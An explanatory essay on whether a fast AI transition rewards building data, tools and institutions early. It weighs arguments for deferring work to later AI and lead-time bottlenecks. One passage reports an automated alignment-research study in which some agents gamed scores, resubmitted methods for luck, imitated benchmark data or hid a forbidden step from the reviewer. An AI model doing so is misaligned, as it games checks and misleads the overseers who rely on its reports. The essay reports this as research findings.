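# Whether a Fast AI Transition Favours Infrastructure and Institutions Built in Advance

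## What does it mean to build something before a fast AI transition?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps people do research, and it may eventually do most research itself. If it does, AI could redo much of today's work in weeks and for little money. Other things would have to exist by then, because they take years to build or because the AI depends on them.

Two projects that may each take five years can differ in how much they still add after a fast AI transition. In the first, a chemist tests compounds by hand in search of a new drug. If AI can later search the same compounds in a fortnight, the chemist's work adds little to what the world would have had anyway, apart from the patients it helped in the meantime. In the second, a team sets up a network to detect new pathogens, with samplers in sewers and airports, a laboratory to sequence the samples, and agreements with hospitals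 and ministries about who notifies whom. Better AI can also read the network's data faster, but it cannot collect last year's samples, and ministries still need time to sign agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count infrastructure for tracking pathogens among the defences that the world should have as soon as possible, along with stocks of protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors.

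Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by at least doubling the rate of technological progress. The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human researchers to doing most research, and it could last decades or only a year or two. An intelligence explosion is a very fast AI transition, in which research effort by AI grows far faster than human research effort ever did. A pre-positioned asset is anything people build before the transition to use during it, whether data, tools, physical capacity, institutions or trained people.

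### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI able to do researchers' work would bring as much technological progress in under ten years as the last century did. To illustrate, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. The Manhattan Project then starts in October 1926, an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this would be like a century in which technology advances as it did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

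The argument starts by comparing the growth of AI research effort with that of human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the AI rate from two trends as they stood in early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI workers each year as the year before. That is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

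While AI contributes little to research, even growth this fast barely changes the total research effort. Once AI effort matches human effort, AI's growth largely determines how fast the total grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades and think it could do so well within one. How fast research effort grows after that depends on how much of AI's growth continues. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI improves the software behind the next AI, and effort grows 25-fold a year. They think there is a roughly even chance that such a software feedback loop would accelerate.

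Progress grows less than proportionally with research effort, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and people working in parallel partly duplicate one another. In a standard growth model with both effects, achieving a century's worth of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly double every year. The conservative scenario easily exceeds this increase, and in the same model it yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

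All of this assumes that AI can substitute for human researchers, so that progress depends on the amount of thinking done and on little else. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that run at their own speed, such as drug trials in people. They have several replies. Overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could carry it even if medicine stood still. AI could get more out of data that already exist. Abundant thinking would also make each experiment better designed, and would draw investment into laboratories and robots. For the drag that remains they raise the requirement tenfold, from roughly a thousand-fold increase in AI research effort to ten thousand-fold. Their conservative ten million still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. (Their closing comparison puts the low case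 at ten billion, which does not match their own table, but the conclusion survives either figure.)

The tenfold allowance is the weak point because it is stipulated, and it assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing experiments. If a result requires following patients for two years, no amount of thinking can produce it in a month. Treating a century of progress in a decade as an average does rescue the headline claim, but medicine, construction and law could then still move at close to their old speed. This unevenness probably matters more than the headline when deciding what to build in advance, since a fast world would run short of the things that are still slow to produce.

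### Deferring, lead time, complements and substitutes

Deferring a task means leaving it for later, better AI to do (much of the literature says "punt"). Someone whose dishwasher arrives on Friday can reasonably defer Thursday's dishes if there are enough clean plates until then. Deferring makes sense when work done now would become obsolete, meaning that later AI would produce the result anyway, before anyone needs it and at little cost.

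Lead time is the time from starting a project to having something usable. An apple tree planted this autumn takes a few years to bear fruit, and adding more gardeners does not make it fruit sooner.

A complement of AI is worth more when AI improves, and a substitute is worth less. Likewise, when electric cars improve, charging points gain value as complements and petrol cars lose value as substitutes.

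Code review is a complement of this sort at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Human review became the constraint after Claude came to write most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A made-up example shows why review gains value. Suppose a programmer spends half the week writing code and half reviewing it. Reviewing twice as fast would save a quarter of the week. Now suppose AI writes the code ten times faster. Writing takes 5% of the old week and review still takes 50%, so the whole job runs only about 1.8 times faster (1/0.55). Reviewing twice as fast would now save 45% of the remaining time.

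The gain lasts until AI can review code as well as people do. After that, the human reviewer is a substitute for AI. Whether something complements AI therefore depends on how capable the AI is, and an asset that takes a long time to build can be a complement when work starts and a substitute by the time it is ready.

### Five kinds of investment

What people can build or save beforehand falls roughly into five kinds:

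- Findings, such as proofs, experimental results or the chemist's list of candidates.
- Data: measurements and records of the world, for example ten years of samples from the same sewers.
- Tools and physical capacity, from software to laboratories, stockpiles and data centres. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI tools for forming accurate beliefs, striking deals and advising decision-makers to be in wide use before an intelligence explosion is under way, and they want data centres spread across democratic countries.
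- Institutions and people, which includes laws, agencies, agreements and trained staff. Their examples are early legal work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space, and the removal of rules that needlessly keep governments from using advanced AI.
- General-purpose resources: money, computing power, influence, and skilled staff who can move from one problem to another. Their owner can decide later what to use them for.

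Real projects combine these kinds. The detection network includes a data archive, machines and agreements, and AI may affect each differently. Sequencing machines bought in 2027 might be obsolete by 2030, while the archive and the agreements keep their value. It usually helps to assess the parts of a project before the whole.

### Three separate questions

People who argue for building early often conflate three questions: whether the asset is worth more in a fast transition than in a slow one, whether it is worth more if built now rather than later, and whether building it is the best current use of the people and money it requires.

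An asset can be worth more in a fast transition without being worth building or buying in advance, and vice versa. A new hospital may be worth less in a fast transition, because AI-designed treatments could soon make its layout and equipment out of date, but still be worth building now for the patients of the next few years. AI labour may be worth a great deal in a fast transition, but if its price falls tenfold a year, as in the trend that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, someone who needs the work done next year should not pay for it today.

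Numbers make the separation clearer. The values below are invented, in arbitrary units, for a detection network.

| | Ready before the transition | Started once the transition is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Fast transition | 100 | 10 |
| Slow transition | 60 | 50 |

The case for building early depends on how much value is lost by waiting, which is the difference along each row, 90 in a fast transition and 10 in a slow one. The finished network is worth more in the fast case, 100 against 60, but that alone is not a reason to build it early. If people could build the same network in a week once the transition had started, the top row would read 100 and 100, and there would be no need to build it early.

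If *p* is the probability of a fast transition, the expected gain from building the network early is 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 80*p*. At a probability of 25%, the gain is 30. If spending the same budget on something else now would bring a gain of 40, that is the better choice, even though the network is worth more in a fast transition and worth more if built early. Building the network early brings the larger gain only if the probability of a fast transition is above 37.5%.

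### How far AI had taken over research by late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial share of the work in AI research, though most of the figures on this come from the companies that sell the AI.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the areas measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges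 that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries a risk.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed when working alone. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are compatible with OpenAI's claim, which assumes human direction, but agents that complete only about a third of the longer tasks alone still need a lot of help. Success also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes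 de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) repeats OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The researchers who worked on the main training phase of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every core idea to people.

How much faster AI research goes as a result is harder to say, and estimates changed during the autumn. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, then spent eleven weeks inside the company. It estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen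 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

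On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this judgement on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). According to the safety document for its newest released model, dated 9 November, that model does not meet the threshold. A fair summary is that AI has made progress about twice as fast at this one company, though the estimate is very uncertain.

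Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost wholly from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial exception, but it states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

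The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's measured pace roughly doubled. The staff may be overestimating their productivity, and the newest model had been in use for only part of the year. Limits on complements to AI, such as computing power, experiments and human decisions, may also prevent much of the gain from raising the company's pace, although the newspaper quotes METR as seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

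These figures describe software-heavy work inside AI companies. They do not show AI taking over laboratory chemistry, let alone installing samplers in sewers. But they have led some forecasters to expect less time before a transition. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, moved their predicted dates later during 2025. By November 2026, however, they expected AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). If they are right, a three-year project that starts now will not be ready by then.

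## Would later AI make today's work obsolete?

If those forecasts are roughly right, many research projects under way today will finish at about the time AI could repeat them cheaply, and some projects are not worth starting. The argument for leaving such work until later predates today's AI and starts from a view of what a discovery is worth.

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats a discovery as making information arrive sooner. When a mathematician proves a theorem, somebody else would probably have proved it eventually, so her work is worth what people gain from having the proof in the meantime. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thinks this gain is small for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will be better equipped to answer. He quotes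 a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. An earlier answer matters a lot for other questions, such as how to make AI safe, so he would have people work on those and leave the timeless ones.

The value of getting an answer earlier depends on when people use it. If a better fertiliser recipe saves farmers a million pounds a year, finding it three years sooner is worth three million. But if a government needs an answer for a single decision in 2030, getting it in 2029 instead of 2031 provides all of its value to that decision, and getting it in 2026 adds almost nothing more.

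A question's subject is a poor guide to whether it can wait. Another member of the reading group objected that the hardest problems in Bostrom's own book are philosophical, because they concern what people mean by "value". If engineers need an answer to one of these problems before they build a powerful AI, that problem is as urgent as the engineering.

### When an hour of work does the most good

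*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, extends the argument from discoveries to all work against existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI research would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy work would have achieved more. She could not be blamed for failing to foresee this, but starting so early exposed her to more bad luck than necessary.

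Ord also gives four reasons to work early. The first is course setting, because a group that is training specialists when it needs generalists loses less if it notices in the first year than in the tenth. The second is self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, which brings benefits in all the years that remain. The third is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later. Invested earnings might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well bring in a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart. The fourth is that some work has serial depth, meaning people must finish one stage before beginning the next, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord is least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knows of suggest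 starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord estimates that specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent now on growth or on finding a better course could produce ten times as much value. If both are measured against the same later hour of research, an hour today could be worth a hundred times more in recruitment than in research. Ord offers both factors as plausible guesses and does not derive them. He still sees a case for some early research if it shows whether a danger is real, gives the field academic credibility or helps a young movement raise funds. The main benefit of such research is better direction or growth rather than the findings themselves.

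In 2014, Ord was planning decades ahead. In a survey he cites, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among the most prominent AI researchers was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. The balance is different over three years. If a cause grows by 20% a year, one hour of work becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, but only 1.7 after three. Savings that earn 3% a year grow by just 9% in three years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, since people can foresee a danger three years away better than one thirty years away. But Ord also notes that effort can be wasted because somebody would have done the work anyway, or done it more easily with later tools, and this concern has become far more important. He could expect that somebody to be a future researcher, but now it may well be AI, at a small fraction of the cost.

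### Searching for drug candidates by hand

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the case for deferring some projects. Their example is a manual search for drug candidates, like the chemist's, where extra money makes a difference only until AI can do the search much faster.

How much a drug search helps patients depends on when AI could find the same drug. As an invented example, suppose a search takes three years and leads to a drug that helps 1,000 patients a year. (Trials add the same delay whoever finds the drug, so they don't affect the comparison.) Without AI, another team would have found the drug 15 years from now, so the search brings it forward by 12 years and helps 12,000 patients. If AI can find the drug five years from now, the search brings it forward by only two years and helps 2,000. If AI can find it two years from now, before the search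 would finish, the search helps nobody and the money spent on it is wasted.

Some people would extend this reasoning to nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a sceptic who argues that most of the challenges they list will come only after superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. If that AI is badly misaligned, pursuing aims its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the remaining problems. The sceptic concludes that only alignment needs work now.

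The second half of this argument fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could help solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a group that uses AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. More capable AI might be able to work out how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control that AI too. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences, both of which they expect late in the intelligence explosion, but they would still like at least some people to develop expertise in these areas.

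### The just-in-time argument

Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has applied the argument for waiting to her own field. She posted *Which questions can't we punt?* in February 2026, writing as "we". It concerns AI strategy, the study of how the transition may go and what people should do about it. The argument has four steps:

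1. AI strategy has more open questions than people have time to answer now.
2. At some point AI, along with growing human attention, will greatly increase the capacity for answering them.
3. An extra piece of research done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps somebody before that point or brings better AI assistance closer.
4. Strategists should therefore give priority to decisions that people must take before then.

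Vaintrob ends this early period when strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, plus a month or two for the new capacity to produce results. Her "eyeballed" guess is five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. Counted from the date of the post, that means early 2031, but possibly as soon as the second half of 2027 or as late as 2041. The range is wide enough to change what people should do, because a question that becomes urgent in 2029 can wait if the threshold arrives in 2027 but not if it arrives in 2031.

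Vaintrob assumes that AI progress will be fairly continuous. Small transformations would then tend to come before large ones, and people facing decisions about extremely advanced AI would have somewhat less advanced AI to help them. She concedes that the order in which capabilities will arrive is unclear. If AI becomes good at strategy relatively late, a great deal could happen before it can help with these decisions.

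For questions about later stages, she reverses the usual burden of proof. Strategists should assume that such a question can wait and work on it now only if they have a particular reason. That an area is important and that few people have worked on it is not enough. This still leaves work to do in most areas:

| Area | Better postponed | Still worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI agents | Rules for managing weaker AI |
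| AI safety | Plans for a superintelligence that appears in a world otherwise like today's | Risks from misaligned AI in the early period, and better concepts for thinking about alignment |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term concentration of power, and coalitions that will guard against later coups |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Some scoping work and perhaps coalition-building |
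| Deals with AI | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal instead of committing sabotage | Whether AI able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |
| Welfare of AI | How exactly companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | When AI might deserve moral concern, and which early choices would be hard to reverse |

Foundational questions also stay on the list, although they are further from any decision. AI might learn to do strategic research within existing concepts before it can devise better ones. If so, clearer concepts from people would make a large amount of AI work more useful, and would stay useful longer than most of what strategists write today.

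Even when a question can wait, Vaintrob often advises working out a low-effort first-pass answer, partly in case it turns out that the question can't wait. A commenter on the post suggested that doing some of the work also shows people what good work on the question looks like, which makes it easier to hand over to AI, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

Anyone who waits also needs to know when to stop waiting. The reading-group notes on Bostrom's book include an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research. He compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars, saying both were too far off to work on productively. A member of the group replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to recognise, but the point at which technical safety work becomes possible might not be, and it might come too late for the work to help.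 The same member proposed defining the point in advance, for example as when AI passes some test or when experts expect human-level AI within a set number of years. Vaintrob's hundredfold threshold marks when help has arrived but not when a postponed question has become urgent, so knowing when to stop waiting depends heavily on following her advice to keep studying the timing of each issue.

The argument is also strongest for strategy because strategy is almost entirely thinking. Another commenter pointed out that preparations such as monitoring for biological threats have their own delays, and deferring them is riskier.

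### How well AI already replaces safety researchers

There has already been a fairly direct test for one kind of research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with experienced safety researchers at finding ways to train faults out of small language models. The ten faults include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request). The agents run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the paper's three authors have ties to Anthropic.

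For each fault, four agents survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trains the model for about half an hour on a single processor, receives a score from a separate evaluator and posts the result for the other agents to build on. Agents may not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data. The evaluator also rejects any method that significantly damages the model's general abilities.

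The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. It is the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. An agent therefore gains nothing by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting another.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' work in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours and had already written a paper on at least one of the faults. The best AI method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

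The agents were cheap as well. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, against the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues pay human researchers. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. (The $128 leaves out processor time for training and the cost of building the benchmarks.)

The gains also extended beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising. For every fault, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the faults in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke them. In an early trial on a much more capable model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model came close to the released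 model's alignment scores on the ten faults, though Chen and colleagues warn that this does not extend to alignment in general.

The comparison favours the AI in two ways. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents could try repeatedly. The AI score is also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that AI can supply promising methods on a scale people cannot match, and that people can then refine them, rather than as a direct contest.

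Even with that allowance, the experiment suggests that a researcher would gain little from spending a day thinking up a training method for a fault that benchmarks already measure. The 30 runs that each began with a researcher's idea did no better than the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But all 60 runs drew on a survey of the published literature, so the result shows only that a human suggestion added nothing once the agents had read the field's earlier work, not that human research was useless to them.

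People also chose the faults and the benchmarks. When agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their methods did not generalise, so the quality of the measurements limited what the agents could achieve. Chen and colleagues picked problems with measurable success, which they contrast with harder ones, such as supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors through. Supervision was not trivial even on the measurable problems, because monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

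AI already does some well-measured research better and more cheaply than specialists working for a day. But people still choose what to measure, and what OpenAI's researchers reported about GPT-6 Astra suggests that people also still supply the core ideas for training frontier models. The chance that later AI will overtake a planned research project therefore varies greatly from one question to the next, and is seldom close to 100%.

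### A discount for work that AI may overtake

Ord based an objection on this uncertainty in the comments on Vaintrob's post. He thinks her argument would succeed if people could tell for certain which topics would, before anyone needed the answers, receive more than 100 times as much work as they could do themselves. Since they cannot, he treats the prospect of AI help as one factor in choosing what to work on, rather than as enough reason to rule out a topic.

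The size of the factor depends on how quickly the value of extra research falls as work accumulates. Ord makes the common assumption that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same value. If *W* is the total work done by the time people need the answer, its value is *k* ln *W* for some constant *k*, and one more hour is worth *k*/*W*. If the total is a hundred times larger, an extra hour is therefore worth a hundredth as much.

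Let *v* be the value of an hour's work today if no extra AI help arrives, and *p* the probability that AI does 100 times as much work in time. The expected value of the hour is (1 − *p*)*v* + *pv*/100. At a probability of 50%, that comes to 0.5*v* + 0.005*v*, or about half of *v*. At 90%, it is 0.1*v* + 0.009*v*, or about a ninth, which Ord rounds to a tenth.

| Probability that AI overtakes the work in time | Value that remains | Discount |
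|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | none |
| 50% | 50.5% | about 2-fold |
| 75% | 25.8% | about 4-fold |
| 90% | 10.9% | about 9-fold |
| 99% | 2.0% | about 50-fold |

Halving a project's expected value often doesn't change which project a researcher should choose, because the value of a person's work varies so much between topics. Suppose a researcher's best project on a late-stage question would be worth three times as much as her best project on an early one if nobody else did the work. If there is a 50% chance that AI will make the late-stage project obsolete, and no chance that it will do the same to the early one, the late-stage project is still worth about 1.5 times as much and she should choose it. If the chance is 90%, the late-stage project is worth only 0.3 times as much and she should choose the early one.

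Logarithmic returns also imply how to divide effort between topics. A planner should move people between topics until an extra hour is worth the same in each. If two topics matter equally, and we ignore the small value the work keeps if AI overtakes it, this happens when (1 − *p*)/*W* is the same for both. Total work on each topic should therefore be proportional to 1 − *p*. A topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much work as one that AI will certainly not overtake, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. With 160 researchers and one topic of each kind, the split would be 100, 50 and 10.

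Ten researchers out of 160 is much more than a small first pass, and Ord makes the same point about his own percentages. But the proportions apply to everyone's combined work on a topic. If 15 people elsewhere are already working on the topic that should have 10, the next researcher should work on a different topic.

Ord notes that he considers only two cases, overwhelming AI help and none, and that he is unsure how best to relax this simplification. One way is to allow for cases in between. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave the total work on a topic unchanged, to multiply it by 10 or to multiply it by 100. An hour of work today then keeps, on average, (1 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3 of its value, or 37%. The average multiplier is also 37, so a planner who relied on it would discount today's work 37-fold, when the correct discount is only 2.7-fold. Nearly all the value of working now comes from the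 cases in which AI helps least, so a forecast of how much AI will help on average is a bad guide to what can wait.

### Planning for worlds without AI help

Someone Ord addresses as Owen replied in the comments. This is almost certainly Owen Cotton-Barratt, since *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* credits him and Vaintrob with a retreat session on which questions people need to answer soon. He accepted the mathematics but doubted that a simple discount was the right way to use it. He argued that work on a question AI will probably take over is useful mainly in worlds where AI does not take it over, so people should ask what those worlds are like and how much difference the work would make there.

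Cotton-Barratt expected worlds without AI help to be significantly worse, because people would face the transition with little automated help in thinking about it. An hour of work might achieve more in those worlds, because few others are contributing, or less, because events are already out of control. For example, Ord's formula values work on a topic with a 90% chance of being overtaken at about 11% of *v*. If work is five times as effective in the worlds without AI help as originally assumed, its expected value rises to about 51% of *v*. If it is only a fifth as effective, the value drops to about 3%. Cotton-Barratt was unsure which way the adjustment goes, but he suspected that this question was more relevant than the discount.

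Ord agreed that conditioning on these worlds is technically correct, though he could not tell whether it changes the result. He found it fairly easy to do within a project, where a researcher working on a late-stage question can imagine that no AI advice arrives in time. It is harder for someone still choosing between projects, who has to compare the whole range of worlds.

They also agreed that people may be able to change which kind of world they end up in. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that timely AI analysis would raise the chance of handling some problem well from 40% to 70%. Each percentage point added to the probability of getting that analysis then raises the chance of success by 0.3 points, so work that brings AI help forward can achieve more than the same effort spent on the problem directly. A commenter wondered whether Forethought should therefore do strategy research at all,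 or should concentrate on making the eventual handover to AI go well, but added that doing a lot of strategy research by hand might be one of the best ways to produce training data for the AI.

The main disagreement was over how sure anyone can be that AI will overtake a given piece of work. Ord thought it hard to be at least 90% sure, except on a few topics. AI companies might keep their best tools from outsiders, or an intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that does not study the question. People might need the analysis earlier than expected, because new ideas take time to gain acceptance. AI might also become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at conceptual and philosophical work. Three independent obstacles, each with a 5% chance of occurring, would lower the probability of timely help to about 86%.

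Cotton-Barratt thought that 90% was often achievable. He argued that something like a technological singularity would bring enormous progress in many directions, and that some of the things people eventually want to do would be far harder than others. If useful analysis becomes very easy long enough before people need it, he argued, somebody will very probably have done it by then, though he did not assume that people would do it as soon as AI made it possible. Similarly, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

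The exact probability that AI will take over a question matters most when it is high. Raising it from 40% to 50% removes about a sixth of the remaining value of work done today, while raising it from 80% to 90% removes nearly half. So two people who both think this outcome "very likely" can reasonably disagree about whether to spend a year on the question.

Both sides could be right about different questions. Dividing up galaxies looks much like Cotton-Barratt's moon example, since the problem probably comes long after AI could help people think about it, and a short delay would do little harm. It is much harder to be 90% sure about which checks on government power will stop working once AI does much of a state's work. The analysis takes conceptual skill, officials need time to accept it, and the problem may arise early in the transition. Even timely AI answers might not be enough for some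 questions. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* distinguishes questions that AI can answer well and safely from questions that people ought to answer for themselves. If people ought to answer for themselves how much power to hand over to AI, they will still have to do much of the thinking, however good the AI's answer is.

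## Which preparations take time that AI cannot shorten?

One commenter pointed out that Vaintrob's case for postponing questions applies to work that is almost entirely thinking, not to preparations with delays of their own, such as biological monitoring and coalition-building. The commenter urged people to work out in advance which preparations have long lead times.

A project's lead time can be split into fixed time and thinking time. Fixed time, *f*, is the part that more or faster thinking does not shorten, such as a trial's follow-up period. Thinking time, *c*, covers design, analysis, planning and drafting. If AI speeds up the thinking by a factor *s*, the lead time falls from *f* + *c* to *f* + *c*/*s*. The project still takes at least *f* however large *s* becomes, so the speed-up cannot exceed (*f* + *c*)/*f*.

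Take a project with two years of fixed time and one year of thinking:

| AI speeds up thinking by | Lead time | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 3 years | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.43 |
| 100 | 2.01 years | 1.49 |
| no limit | 2 years | 1.5 |

If a project includes a year of thinking, doubling the speed of thinking saves six months, while going from 10 to 100 times the original speed saves only about one more month. Computer engineers know this limit on speedups as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only as far as the steps that must run in sequence allow.

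The formula assumes that thinking and waiting happen at different times. If people can do the thinking while they wait, this project takes two years with or without AI. Waits that run at the same time take only as long as the longest one, but waits that must follow one another (Ord's serial depth) add up.

### Weak links

Economists have applied the same idea to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. For two tasks with outputs *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, total output in a basic version of their model is

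*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one. Each task is then a "weak link", so even if one task's output becomes infinite, total output cannot exceed the other's. With σ at one half, the equation becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂), which is the lead-time formula in another form. If a team could finish 1/*f* projects a year when limited only by waiting, and *s*/*c* when limited only by thinking, it can finish 1/(*f* + *c*/*s*) when limited by both.

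Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the United States have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kinds of task. But if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, and had only used better machines for those already automated, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues the past pattern, their model projects growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model projects that incomes will explode, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that limit output. These numbers are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses automated in which year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

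Economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do largely because of the weight they give to such bottlenecks, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

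Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, replies more directly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that if AI can do 19 tasks in 20 and people must still do the last one, the workers AI frees can all move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This is Amdahl's ceiling again (1/0.05 = 20), and a 20-fold gain would leave plenty of time to automate the last task.

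Binder's reply works for delays caused by a shortage of workers, but not for delays of fixed length. If a patient must be followed for two years, assigning twenty nurses does not shorten that to five weeks. So even if Bayesian Investor and Binder are right about growth, a preparation that requires a fixed period may still take about as long as it does today.

### How long things take

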